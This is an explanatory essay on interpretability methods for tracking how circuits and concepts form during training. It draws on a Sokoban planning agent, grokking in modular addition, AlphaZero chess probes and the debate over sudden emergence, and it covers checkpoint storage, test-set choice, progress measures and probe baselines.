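Storage is hardly a constraint for a small network. The 1,285,125 weights of DRC(3,3) take 4 bytes each, and Adam's two averages triple the total. A large language model might use 14 bytes per weight during training: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the averages.

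| | DRC(3,3) | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, working weights only | 5.1 MB | 14 GB |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 15.4 MB | 98 GB |
| 34 checkpoints with optimiser state | 0.5 GB | 3.3 TB |
| 2,000 checkpoints with optimiser state | 31 GB | 196 TB |

Real files can be somewhat larger. *ReMDM Planner*, a release of game-playing networks, lists a full saved state of 80 MB for a network with 5.2 million weights. Three 4-byte numbers per weight would take up only 62 MB.

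Someone training a small Sokoban agent can therefore save a checkpoint every million steps throughout the run and use coarse and dense passes only for the analysis, which takes far more time than saving. For the larger model, it makes sense to save the weights often and the optimiser state rarely. Keeping the full state at only 5 of the 34 checkpoints would cut total storage from 3.3 TB to about 0.9 TB.

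### Which states to test on

A researcher can test every checkpoint on the same states, or let each checkpoint play and measure it on the states it reaches. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a probe tries to read the next push from the agent's activations. It succeeds in 90% of easy states, with one box left, and 50% of hard states, with several left. Between checkpoints A and B, the agent learns to walk between boxes more efficiently, but the part that plans pushes doesn't change at all. Checkpoint A often runs out of time with several boxes left, so only 30% of the states it visits are easy. Checkpoint B quickly gets down to the last box, and 80% of its states are easy. On their own states, the scores are

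A: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%

B: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Testing both checkpoints on both sets of states, and on a fixed set that is half easy and half hard, shows no improvement in a planning circuit, though a plot of the original scores would seem to show one.

| | States A visits | States B visits | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Checkpoint B | 62% | 82% | 70% |

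The scores change only with the states (left to right), not with the network (top to bottom). If the planning had improved, B would score higher than A on the same states.

But each checkpoint's own states are worth measuring too, because the agent learns from them. A circuit that works well on the fixed set may have had little influence on the reward if the agent rarely reached states where the circuit was useful. An early checkpoint may also do badly on a position from late in a solved game only because the agent had not yet reached a similar one. The agent's own states are better for working out why training strengthened a circuit, though the fixed set is better for finding out whether it has formed.

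The choice of fixed test set also affects the result. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on ordinary Boxoban levels and on a medium-difficulty set. Between 1 billion and 2 billion training steps, its success rate rose from 99.2% to 99.3% on the ordinary levels and from 70.4% to 76.6% on the medium ones. Anyone using only the ordinary levels would have concluded that the agent had stopped improving.

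Even the direction of a trend can depend on which levels are tested. Late in training, the benefit of extra thinking time held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The team speculates that the agent had become better at judging when to think on medium levels. Extra time also has less room to help once the agent solves more levels without it, so a shrinking benefit doesn't show that the planning circuit is decaying.

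A good fixed set of test states combines states from early, middle and late checkpoints, uses levels held out of training, and separates easy states from hard ones so that results can be reported for each. It also needs states that exercise the circuit being studied. For a circuit that chooses between two routes, these are boards where one box has two equally good routes to its target.

For agents with memory, such as DRC(3,3), it is better to start every checkpoint with an empty memory and show each one the same sequence of boards. Copying one checkpoint's memory into another would be unsafe because the same channel may mean something different there. The length of the sequence also matters because the agent needs time to form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode when they trained their probes because the plan was still forming.

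Fixed states alone aren't enough for concepts such as "box push direction", because the same board can need different labels for two checkpoints that act differently. Bush and colleagues therefore ran each checkpoint for 1,000 episodes to train its probes and another 500 to test them. The amount of data varied between checkpoints, since one that solves nothing plays every episode to the time limit of at least 115 steps, while the finished agent's test episodes averaged about 26 steps. A compromise is to start every checkpoint from the same boards and let it play from there. The same team did this when measuring the benefit of extra thinking time, giving every checkpoint the same kind of test on 1,000 medium levels.

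### Runs with public checkpoints

Researchers can skip the training if someone has already published a suitable run. In July 2024, the research organisation FAR AI released checkpoints of its Sokoban agents as *learned-planner*. It uploaded five runs of DRC(3,3) and five of a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves. The accompanying description, *Trained learned planners* by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, points to a settings file for each checkpoint and to probes trained on the agents.

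The description doesn't give the spacing between checkpoints, but the folder names contain step numbers, so a researcher can work it out before downloading anything. The checkpoints are much less useful for forked runs without optimiser state, so that is worth checking for too.

Other releases are less suitable for studying training. *ReMDM Planner* has a collection for the survival game Craftax that lists each agent at its latest training step. For each of five games, *Finding the Time to Think in Real-Time RL* provides one base planner and one policy that decides how long to plan, but it lists no intermediate checkpoints.

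Taufeeque and colleagues compared the finished networks from all five DRC(3,3) runs in the FAR AI collection. They reported when the winner-takes-all structure formed in one run, but did not report this for the other four. Anyone can use the published checkpoints to look for the same change in those four without training a new agent.

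## Track a known circuit through the weights

A progress measure is a number, computed at every checkpoint, that tracks how far a particular circuit has formed. For the kernels that make two routes compete in the Sokoban agent, a researcher can compute the number directly from the weights, without choosing test states or playing any levels. But the formula can make a gradual change look sudden, and the circuit's parts may have done something different earlier in training.

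### The first case: modular addition

In 2022, Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure for a task whose training they had analysed mathematically. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead derives its measures by reverse-engineering a trained network.

Their network was a small transformer, the design behind most language models. It learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

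The trained network adds by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. It turns a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c with terms of the form

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

Each term equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. With a single value of k, though, the best wrong answer still scores about 0.998. The network combines five values of k, its key frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

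They used these two ablations to measure earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when its output keeps everything except the key frequencies. A network that has memorised its answers doesn't depend on a few frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the rotation circuit.

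| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit grew during the 8,000 epochs in which neither training loss nor test loss changed. Test loss dropped only when weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, removed the weights that stored the memorised answers.

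### How much warning do they give?

Nanda and colleagues' measure changed thousands of epochs before the behaviour did, but they could not tell from their curves when the test loss would drop. They also knew the key frequencies only because they had the finished network. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour still come from looking back over completed runs.

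Restricted loss can also fall only shortly before test loss does. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted the measure to a network that learns whether two numbers have the same parity. In four runs, it stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and fell only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss.

Lin and Wang found an earlier change by restarting training from many points on the plateau, raising or lowering weight decay for 500 epochs, and recording when each copy generalised. For early restarts, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect. For later ones, larger increases consistently brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed run reached 90% test accuracy. A flat progress measure is therefore weak evidence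 that training has stalled, but checking this way takes a lot of compute, with 3,310 restarted copies needed for one run alone.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that don't require understanding the circuit first. They reveal hidden progress on several tasks, but the paper acknowledges that they are harder to interpret than measures tied to a known algorithm. When the circuit is already known, as it is for route choice in Sokoban, there is little reason to use the less interpretable ones.

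### Winner-takes-all in the Sokoban agent

At every checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) run, Taufeeque and colleagues computed two averages for the winner-takes-all kernels, which connect the short-term box channels.

Self-connection strength is the average weight of the kernels that connect a direction to itself, such as box-down to box-down. A positive value means that the direction reinforces itself. Cross-inhibition strength is the average weight of the kernels that connect different directions, such as box-down to box-right. Despite the name, it is negative when the directions suppress each other and positive when they excite each other. A third measure combines the two:

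normalised difference = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

It ranges from −1 to +1, and +1 means that directions reinforce themselves and suppress one another.

| Training steps | Self | Cross | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 million | Near zero | Near zero | About −1 |
| 10–19 million | Becomes positive | Becomes negative | Rises to +1 |
| 19–2,000 million | Grows to about 0.5 | Strengthens to about −0.2 | Stays at +1 |

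Taufeeque and colleagues call the middle period a rapid phase transition and conclude that the full structure had emerged by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

### What the jump measures

The third measure can jump while the weights barely change. In the table below, the first two rows are invented and the third uses the approximate final values.

| Self | Cross | Normalised difference | Plain difference (self − cross) |
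|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | +0.001 | −1 | −0.002 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | +1 | +0.002 |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +1 | +0.7 |

Between the first two rows, each average changes by 0.002, but the normalised difference moves across its entire range. Between the second and third rows, the self-connection becomes 500 times stronger, but the normalised difference doesn't change.

This follows from the formula. When self is positive and cross is negative, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the result is exactly +1 whatever the sizes of the two averages. When the signs are reversed, it is exactly −1. The result falls between these values only when both averages have the same sign. So the curve leaves −1 when the first average changes sign and reaches +1 when the second one does. The figure of 19 million steps marks when the second average changed sign and doesn't measure how strong the competition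 was by then.

The toy calculation for the two-route puzzle shows why strength matters. Its self and cross weights were 1.2 and −0.6, and at every update the gap between the routes grew by a factor equal to their plain difference, 1.8. With weights of +0.001 and −0.001, the factor would be 0.002 and any lead would vanish at once, yet the normalised difference would be +1 in both cases. (The averages from the real network don't fit into this equation directly, because each direction has several channels, the kernels feed four different gates, and the picture of the board keeps adding activation.)

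How sudden the transition looks also depends on the horizontal axis. On a linear plot of the whole run, the period from 10 to 19 million steps takes up less than half a percent of the width and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic plot that starts at 1 million steps, it takes up about 8%. The "rapid" transition lasted about 1,760 weight updates.

The change of sign still seems to be real. Random drift around zero would probably have flipped the measure back at some point, but it kept its new sign for the rest of the run. The initial value of −1 is harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the directions may have excited each other at first, but both averages were so close to zero that the value could just as well be an accident of the starting weights. It is safest to say that the network had the signs needed for competition by 19 million steps and kept strengthening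 the competition long afterwards.

### The wider dispute about sudden emergence

Language model researchers have argued about the same problem since some abilities seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, and the digits are independent, its score rises slowly at first and then sharply, from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%.

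"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Counting wrong digits, instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct, showed smooth improvement with model size on the same outputs. Larger test sets also showed that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, did better than chance. In a collection of published cases from the BIG-Bench benchmark, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics.

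Several replies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds. Their results fell into two clusters, with few models in between, even under a continuous error score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

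These replies are good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every case, and Barez and colleagues conclude the same. But a continuous metric isn't a complete safeguard. The normalised difference in Sokoban is continuous except where both averages are exactly zero, and it can still swing from one extreme to the other over a tiny change in the weights. Taking the measure from inside the network doesn't prevent this, because a formula can distort weights as easily as test scores.

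Evidence is more convincing when different kinds of measures agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends plotting several together, including the circuit's causal strength, meaning how much the behaviour depends on the circuit. For winner-takes-all, the minimum would be the two raw averages, the plain difference and the effect of an ablation.

### When the circuit starts to matter

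Taufeeque and colleagues cut the kernels between box-down and box-right in the finished agent, which left both routes active. A researcher could repeat this ablation at every checkpoint on a fixed set of boards with two equally good routes, and record how often only one route remains after the second move, with the kernels intact and with them cut.

As an invented example, suppose that at 19 million steps one route remains on 20% of boards whether or not the kernels are intact, and that at 60 million steps one route remains on 75% of boards with the kernels intact and 25% with them cut. The pattern would have been present at 19 million steps but would have started to affect the agent's choices only later. If cutting the kernels already made a large difference at 19 million steps, the normalised curve would have given roughly the right date.

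An ablation can miss a working mechanism if the early agent never represents two routes at once. To test whether the kernels can select between routes, the researcher could write two equally strong ones into the path channels by hand and check whether one wins out. Ablating the kernels on ordinary boards would still be needed to test whether the agent relies on them for this selection.

Late in training, the curve of a circuit's weights could also stay high while the agent comes to depend on something else. Biderman and colleagues describe research on language models in which induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, became less important as the models memorised individual tasks in their weights.

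Comparing when a circuit formed with the learning curve can't replace an ablation. Guez and colleagues separately trained a DRC(3,3) that solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps. If Taufeeque and colleagues' agent learned at a similar pace, it acquired most of its skill in the same short period as the winner-takes-all pattern and whatever else it needed. Almost any circuit that formed then would seem to coincide with the improvement.

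### Labels from the finished network

Taufeeque and colleagues identified the box channels in the finished network and measured the kernels between those channels at earlier checkpoints. This comparison is reliable only if the channels already had the same functions at those checkpoints, but Biderman and colleagues cite a study of language models in which the neurons behind a mechanism changed considerably while the mechanism itself persisted.

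Suppose channels A and B represent box-down and box-right in the finished agent, but channels C and D did so at 8 million steps, with a self-connection of 0.3 and a cross-connection of −0.1. At that point A and B were idle, and the weights between them were close to zero. A measure built on A and B would show no competition at 8 million steps and strong competition later. The researcher would conclude that the mechanism had just formed, when it had only moved from C and D to A and B. The flat stretch before 10 million steps in the real agent could hide such a move.

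Relabelling the channels at each checkpoint would settle the question. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program to find the corresponding channels in networks from other seeds, and it could do this too. For each channel, the program measures how well the activation on a square predicts a future push from that square in a given direction. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random square with such a push has a higher activation than a random square without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the program labels a channel if its score is above 0.95. It counts a channel as short-term if it predicts the next step better than a step 50 moves away.

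The researcher would then compute the self and cross averages twice at each checkpoint, once with the final labels and once with the fresh ones. If the program finds short-term box channels before 10 million steps and the weights between them are close to zero, the competition formed later. If the fresh labels show competition that the final labels miss, other channels produced it. If the program finds no box channels at all, the network probably had no plans of this kind for the kernels to select between.

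Relabeling channels at each checkpoint can also create an artificial jump. When a channel's AUC rises from 0.94 to 0.96, it may cross the threshold for a label, and the averages then change because they include its kernels. Plotting each channel's AUC alongside the averages would show when this happens. Early checkpoints are also harder to label because the agent often fails to carry out what it seems to be planning, so a channel that represents its current plan may predict its later pushes badly.

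### Circuits that left no trace

Relabelling can find the same mechanism in different channels, but it won't find a different mechanism that once did the same job and then disappeared. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem in modular addition by tracking every possible frequency from the start. All of them were present in the random initial weights, but only three to five survived training. Comparing these with the frequencies that disappeared showed that those that began stronger were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate.

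Ding and colleagues could do this because the mathematics gives a complete list of candidates. Nobody has such a list of the ways a Sokoban agent might choose between routes. The nearest equivalent is excluded loss, which let Nanda and colleagues follow the memorised answers without knowing how the network stored them. In Sokoban, the runs with the winner-takes-all kernels cut would serve the same purpose. If an early checkpoint builds two routes and still settles on one without those kernels, another mechanism is making the choice, and that checkpoint is worth a full analysis of its own.

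### The missing curve for plan extension

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the plan extension kernels, which lengthen a route square by square, and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases. Their figures cover only winner-takes-all, so they don't establish when plan extension formed or which came first. Extension plausibly came first, since two routes have to exist before they can compete, but the competing channels could also have formed first, around the short fragments that the network produces directly from the picture of the board.

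For an idealised box-right channel, a simple measure of plan extension could be the kernel's weight on the left-hand neighbour minus the average of the other eight weights, after correcting for the channel's offset. Plotting this difference without normalising it, beside the raw self and cross averages, would show which set of weights grew first and avoid the sign problem that affects the published curve.

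## Read concepts from each checkpoint with probes

Researchers can track a circuit through its weights only after finding it. Probes need less preparation. If researchers can label positions with a concept, such as "Black's queen can be captured", they can train a probe to read that concept from each checkpoint's activations. The results show when the concept became readable, but the agent may have started using it later or may never use it.

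### From a concept to a curve

The first step is to choose a concept that a program can label, since a study of fifty checkpoints may need millions of labels. Some concepts depend only on the current position, such as whether a chess player still has both bishops. Others depend on what the agent does later, such as which way a Sokoban agent will next push a box off a square.

The researcher then runs a set of positions through each checkpoint and records the activations z of every layer. For a concept with a numerical value c, a linear probe makes the prediction

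ĉ = w · z + b

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint by minimising

mean[ (ĉ − c)² ] + λ( Σ|wᵢ| + |b| )

The λ term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so each probe uses only a small part of the layer. The score, r², is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. If predicting the average gives a squared error of 2 and the probe's is 0.5, r² is 0.75. The researcher computes r² on positions the probe wasn't trained on and plots it against training steps.

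Probes have to be simple. The board already contains all the information about a chess position, and no layer can add to it, so a powerful enough probe could compute the concept from the raw board. A linear probe can't compute much itself, so a high score suggests that the network has put the concept into an easily readable form.

### Baselines

Even a linear probe can score well when the network has learned nothing. A probe on the raw observation shows how much of the score comes from the input. If it scores as well as the probe on the activations, the network has added nothing that the probe can detect.

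An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline, because some of the many ways random weights combine inputs will happen to be useful. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this with inputs computed from two hidden numbers. They passed the inputs through a network with random weights and trained a linear probe to recover the numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe recovered them almost perfectly. One layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, so a good probe score there means little without the untrained network's score for comparison.

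A checkpoint saved before the first update provides this baseline without extra work. For concepts that depend on the agent's behaviour, an untrained agent behaves differently and so produces different labels. A fair comparison therefore gives both networks the boards from the trained agent's games and uses the trained agent's labels for both.

Researchers can also give the probe meaningless labels. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as an extra concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes training probes of increasing size on both true and shuffled labels. If a bigger probe improves as much on the shuffled labels as on the true ones, the improvement comes from the probe's capacity.

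Probe performance can fall as training continues. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) uses probes to read the current subgoal from a model trained on recorded behaviour in a gridworld. Averaged over ten seeds, the probes did worse on checkpoints taken after more than 100,000 training steps. Someone who probed only the last checkpoint would have underestimated how readable the subgoals had been earlier in training.

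### When to retrain the probe and when to freeze it

A researcher can train a new probe at every checkpoint to see whether the concept is readable at all. Training one probe on the finished agent and applying it unchanged to the earlier checkpoints shows whether the concept is readable there along the same directions as in the finished agent.

Suppose the finished agent represents "holding the key" along one direction, and an earlier checkpoint represents it equally strongly along a direction 30° away. The frozen probe measures only the component along its own direction, so the gap between its average scores for "key" and "no key" shrinks to cos 30°, or about 87%, of what it would be without the rotation. At 90° the gap vanishes, although a retrained probe would still read the concept.

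| Retrained probe | Frozen probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is missing, or in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| High | Low | The concept is present along different directions |
| High | High | The directions are already close to the final ones |

A frozen probe can keep working after the representation it reads has rotated, so the angle of rotation is worth measuring separately. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied them to models that developers had produced by training those four further. The direction from safe to unsafe had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027.

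Those models all started from a fully trained model, whereas a Sokoban agent starts from random weights, so its early checkpoints are much less likely to share directions with the final one. By contrast, Tsatsos found that the available checkpoints of the same language models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed, with activations almost exactly parallel to the originals. A frozen probe would probably work on those checkpoints, but it would have little change to detect.

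Concepts that depend on the agent's behaviour need new labels at every checkpoint, whether the probe is frozen or retrained. A frozen probe keeps its weights, but the researcher still has to test it against what the agent did at that checkpoint.

### When AlphaZero learned human chess concepts

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A tree search uses both to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million updates, saved a checkpoint every thousand, and studied the network without the search.

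The team took some of its concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from the formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. It added 116 concepts of its own, such as forks and pins. The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, using the same positions and labels for every checkpoint.

The team plotted each concept as a grid, with the network's 20 layers along one axis and training steps along the other, and coloured each cell by the probe's score. They called these what-when-where plots, because each shows what concept the network learned, when in training, and where in the network.

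Many concepts started to become more readable at around 32,000 steps. Early on, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position. Their accuracy rose substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes after ten layers predicted the evaluation with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar plots.

The network may not have finished learning these concepts when it reached the 128,000-step plateau. At 100,000 steps, the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, which would slow any further change. McGrath and colleagues also warn that the timing of the earlier burst depends on their settings, such as how often the program that generated the games received new weights.

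The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of checkpoint. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. The network had probably used it for a further computation and then discarded it, or converted it into a form the probe couldn't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed it. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate, however, became easier to read all the way through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

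A low score can also come from the probe. Concepts involving pawns often scored badly, perhaps because there are many pawns and the penalty on weights stops the probe from reading all of them. Or the network may evaluate positions differently from the label. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. The probe rated twelve of them more favourably for White than Stockfish did, and Black's queen could be captured in all twelve. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search will find the capture, but AlphaZero's network benefits from detecting it immediately.

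### Piece values and openings

To connect the concepts with the agent's judgement, the team predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts at each checkpoint:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

In one version, c contained the differences between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, so the weights w show what each piece seemed to be worth to the network. After 128,000 steps, these weights had approached the piece values that beginners learn. In another version, c contained Stockfish's broader concepts. Material, the total worth of the pieces, began to predict the value estimate at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, roughly when the probes began to read many of these concepts well.

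Kramnik arrived at a similar timeline by watching games between checkpoints, before he had seen the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely, while the 32,000-step version evaluated it well. The main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 steps the agent was much better at evaluating which attacks would succeed. His assessment is valuable support because it is based on the agent's play rather than on probes.

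AlphaZero's openings changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, its network gave the 20 legal first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1. e4 (advancing the king's pawn two squares) within about 10,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from about 20% to 80%.

The variety of human players' first moves changed in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the moves, which is 0 bits if everyone plays the same move and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally common.

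| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, three runs | 4.32 bits | 2.76 to 3.02 bits |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the 20th century) |

Human players overwhelmingly preferred 1. e4 at first and gradually explored alternatives, while AlphaZero started by trying all the opening moves and later dropped most of them. A network with random weights has to start near 4.32 bits of entropy, and the human figure for the years 1400–1800 comes from only 135 games, so the contrast is less surprising than it looks.

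Runs also differed in which opening moves they favoured. Black has two main replies to the Ruy Lopez, the Berlin defence and the traditional pawn move. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and favoured the pawn move. Grandmasters took a long time to appreciate the Berlin, but at least one AlphaZero run favoured it soon after mastering the basics. Runs can therefore acquire concepts in much the same order and still end up with different move preferences.

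### Later work on chess and Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probes AlphaZero agents that play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. It also tests the agents' behaviour in positions where they need a particular concept to win. The agent's results on these tests improved about halfway through training, and its success rate rose earlier with search than with the network alone. Behavioural tests are a useful addition to any probe study because they show when an agent starts to use a concept, whereas probes only show when the concept is present.

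Probes can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead looks for concepts in AlphaZero that human players may not have. The researchers used the training history to select complex positions, extracted candidate concepts from the activations, and kept those they could teach to another AI agent. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions. Earlier checkpoints are usually used to study training, but here they helped identify concepts in the finished agent.

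Most later chess studies examine finished networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts are clearest in a chess transformer's early layers and fade in deeper ones, as the concept of threats did in AlphaZero. In Leela Chess Zero, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that preferences for Stockfish's concepts were erratic in the early layers and followed smooth trends from layer 11 on.

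*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. As the title indicates, higher skill levels involve deeper layers even though the weights stay fixed. When a concept moves deeper between two checkpoints, researchers should therefore check that both were playing under the same conditions before attributing the change to training.

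Researchers have also begun to study how networks compute these concepts. Cruz used activation patching on Leela. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's layers with sparse approximations, in which few parts are active at once, so that they could follow individual pathways and test them by intervention. Applying this method to Leela's earlier checkpoints would show how the network came to compute a concept, which the AlphaZero plots can't show.

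### Plans at fifty Sokoban checkpoints

Bush and colleagues took 50 checkpoints from early in their Sokoban agent's training and probed each for two concepts: where the agent will walk and where it will push boxes. They retrained the probes for each checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour.

Most squares have the label "never", because the agent won't push a box off them again. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the five labels and takes their unweighted average. That probe would score 0.95 on "never" and 0 on the four directions, for a macro F1 of 0.19.

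These are the scores for box pushes in the finished agent:

| Probe reads | Never | Up | Down | Left | Right | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, one square | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Board, one square | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The probe on the network does much better than either probe on the board. But the baseline's score doubles when its input includes the neighbouring squares, and after several layers the network's activations at one square contain information from far beyond its neighbours. An untrained DRC would mix information across the board in a similar way, so it would make a fairer baseline.

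Macro F1 for both concepts rose mostly near the start of the 50 checkpoints in all three layers, so probes could read the plan early in training.

The team then tested whether each checkpoint could improve its plan when given more time. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks of computation before its first move. They read the plan after every tick and scored it against what the agent later did. In the finished agent, macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks. They measured each checkpoint's gain by subtracting its score at the first tick from its score at the fifteenth, and found that the gain also appeared early in training.

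A higher macro F1 means that the plan is a better prediction of what the agent will do. Bush and colleagues interpret it as a better plan, but an agent that consistently followed a bad plan would also score well, so the result needs to be paired with a measure of the agent's success.

For that measure, Bush and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint normally failed but solved after standing still for five steps. Checkpoints with higher macro F1 solved more of these extra levels, as did checkpoints whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks. They conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra time only once its plans are sufficiently well formed.

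### Why two rising curves correlate

That conclusion is plausible, especially as steering experiments had shown that the finished agent acts on these plans. But the correlation adds less support than it seems to, because almost any two abilities that improve during training will correlate across checkpoints. In this invented example, the two quantities have nothing to do with each other:

| Checkpoint | Probe score | Extra levels solved |
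|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.90 only because both go up. From one checkpoint to the next, the probe score changes by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the figure for the extra levels changes by 2, 1, 4 and 1 percentage points. These changes have zero correlation.

Comparing changes is therefore a better test, and 50 checkpoints are enough to try it. It still can't rule out a common cause, though. If the agent learned to recognise walls between one checkpoint and the next, its plans and its use of extra time might both improve without one depending on the other. Measurement noise is also a bigger problem for small changes than for overall levels.

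To tell whether the plan causes the extra solved levels or only occurs alongside them, a researcher has to change the plan while leaving the rest of the checkpoint alone. One way is to let the agent stand still for five steps and remove the part of its memory that lies along the probe's directions at every tick. If the plan is the cause, the agent should fail most of those levels. Removing random directions of the same size should do much less damage.

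The opposite test gives the agent the plan without the time. The researcher runs one copy of the checkpoint for 15 ticks, takes only the part of its memory that the probe reads, and inserts it into a second copy that has to move immediately. If the second copy solves most of the extra levels, the plan is enough to explain the benefit. Bush and colleagues did something similar with the finished agent. They added plan directions by hand, and the agent solved levels that normally required extra time. Running both tests at every checkpoint would show whether the plan began to matter as soon as the probe could read it or only later.

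A more specific behavioural test would also help. In levels where the agent must look down a corridor before its first push, the finished agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively. This pattern is expected if the plan spreads through the network a few squares at a time. A checkpoint that was only getting better at Sokoban in general would have no particular reason to show it.

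### Attention in three versions of Pong

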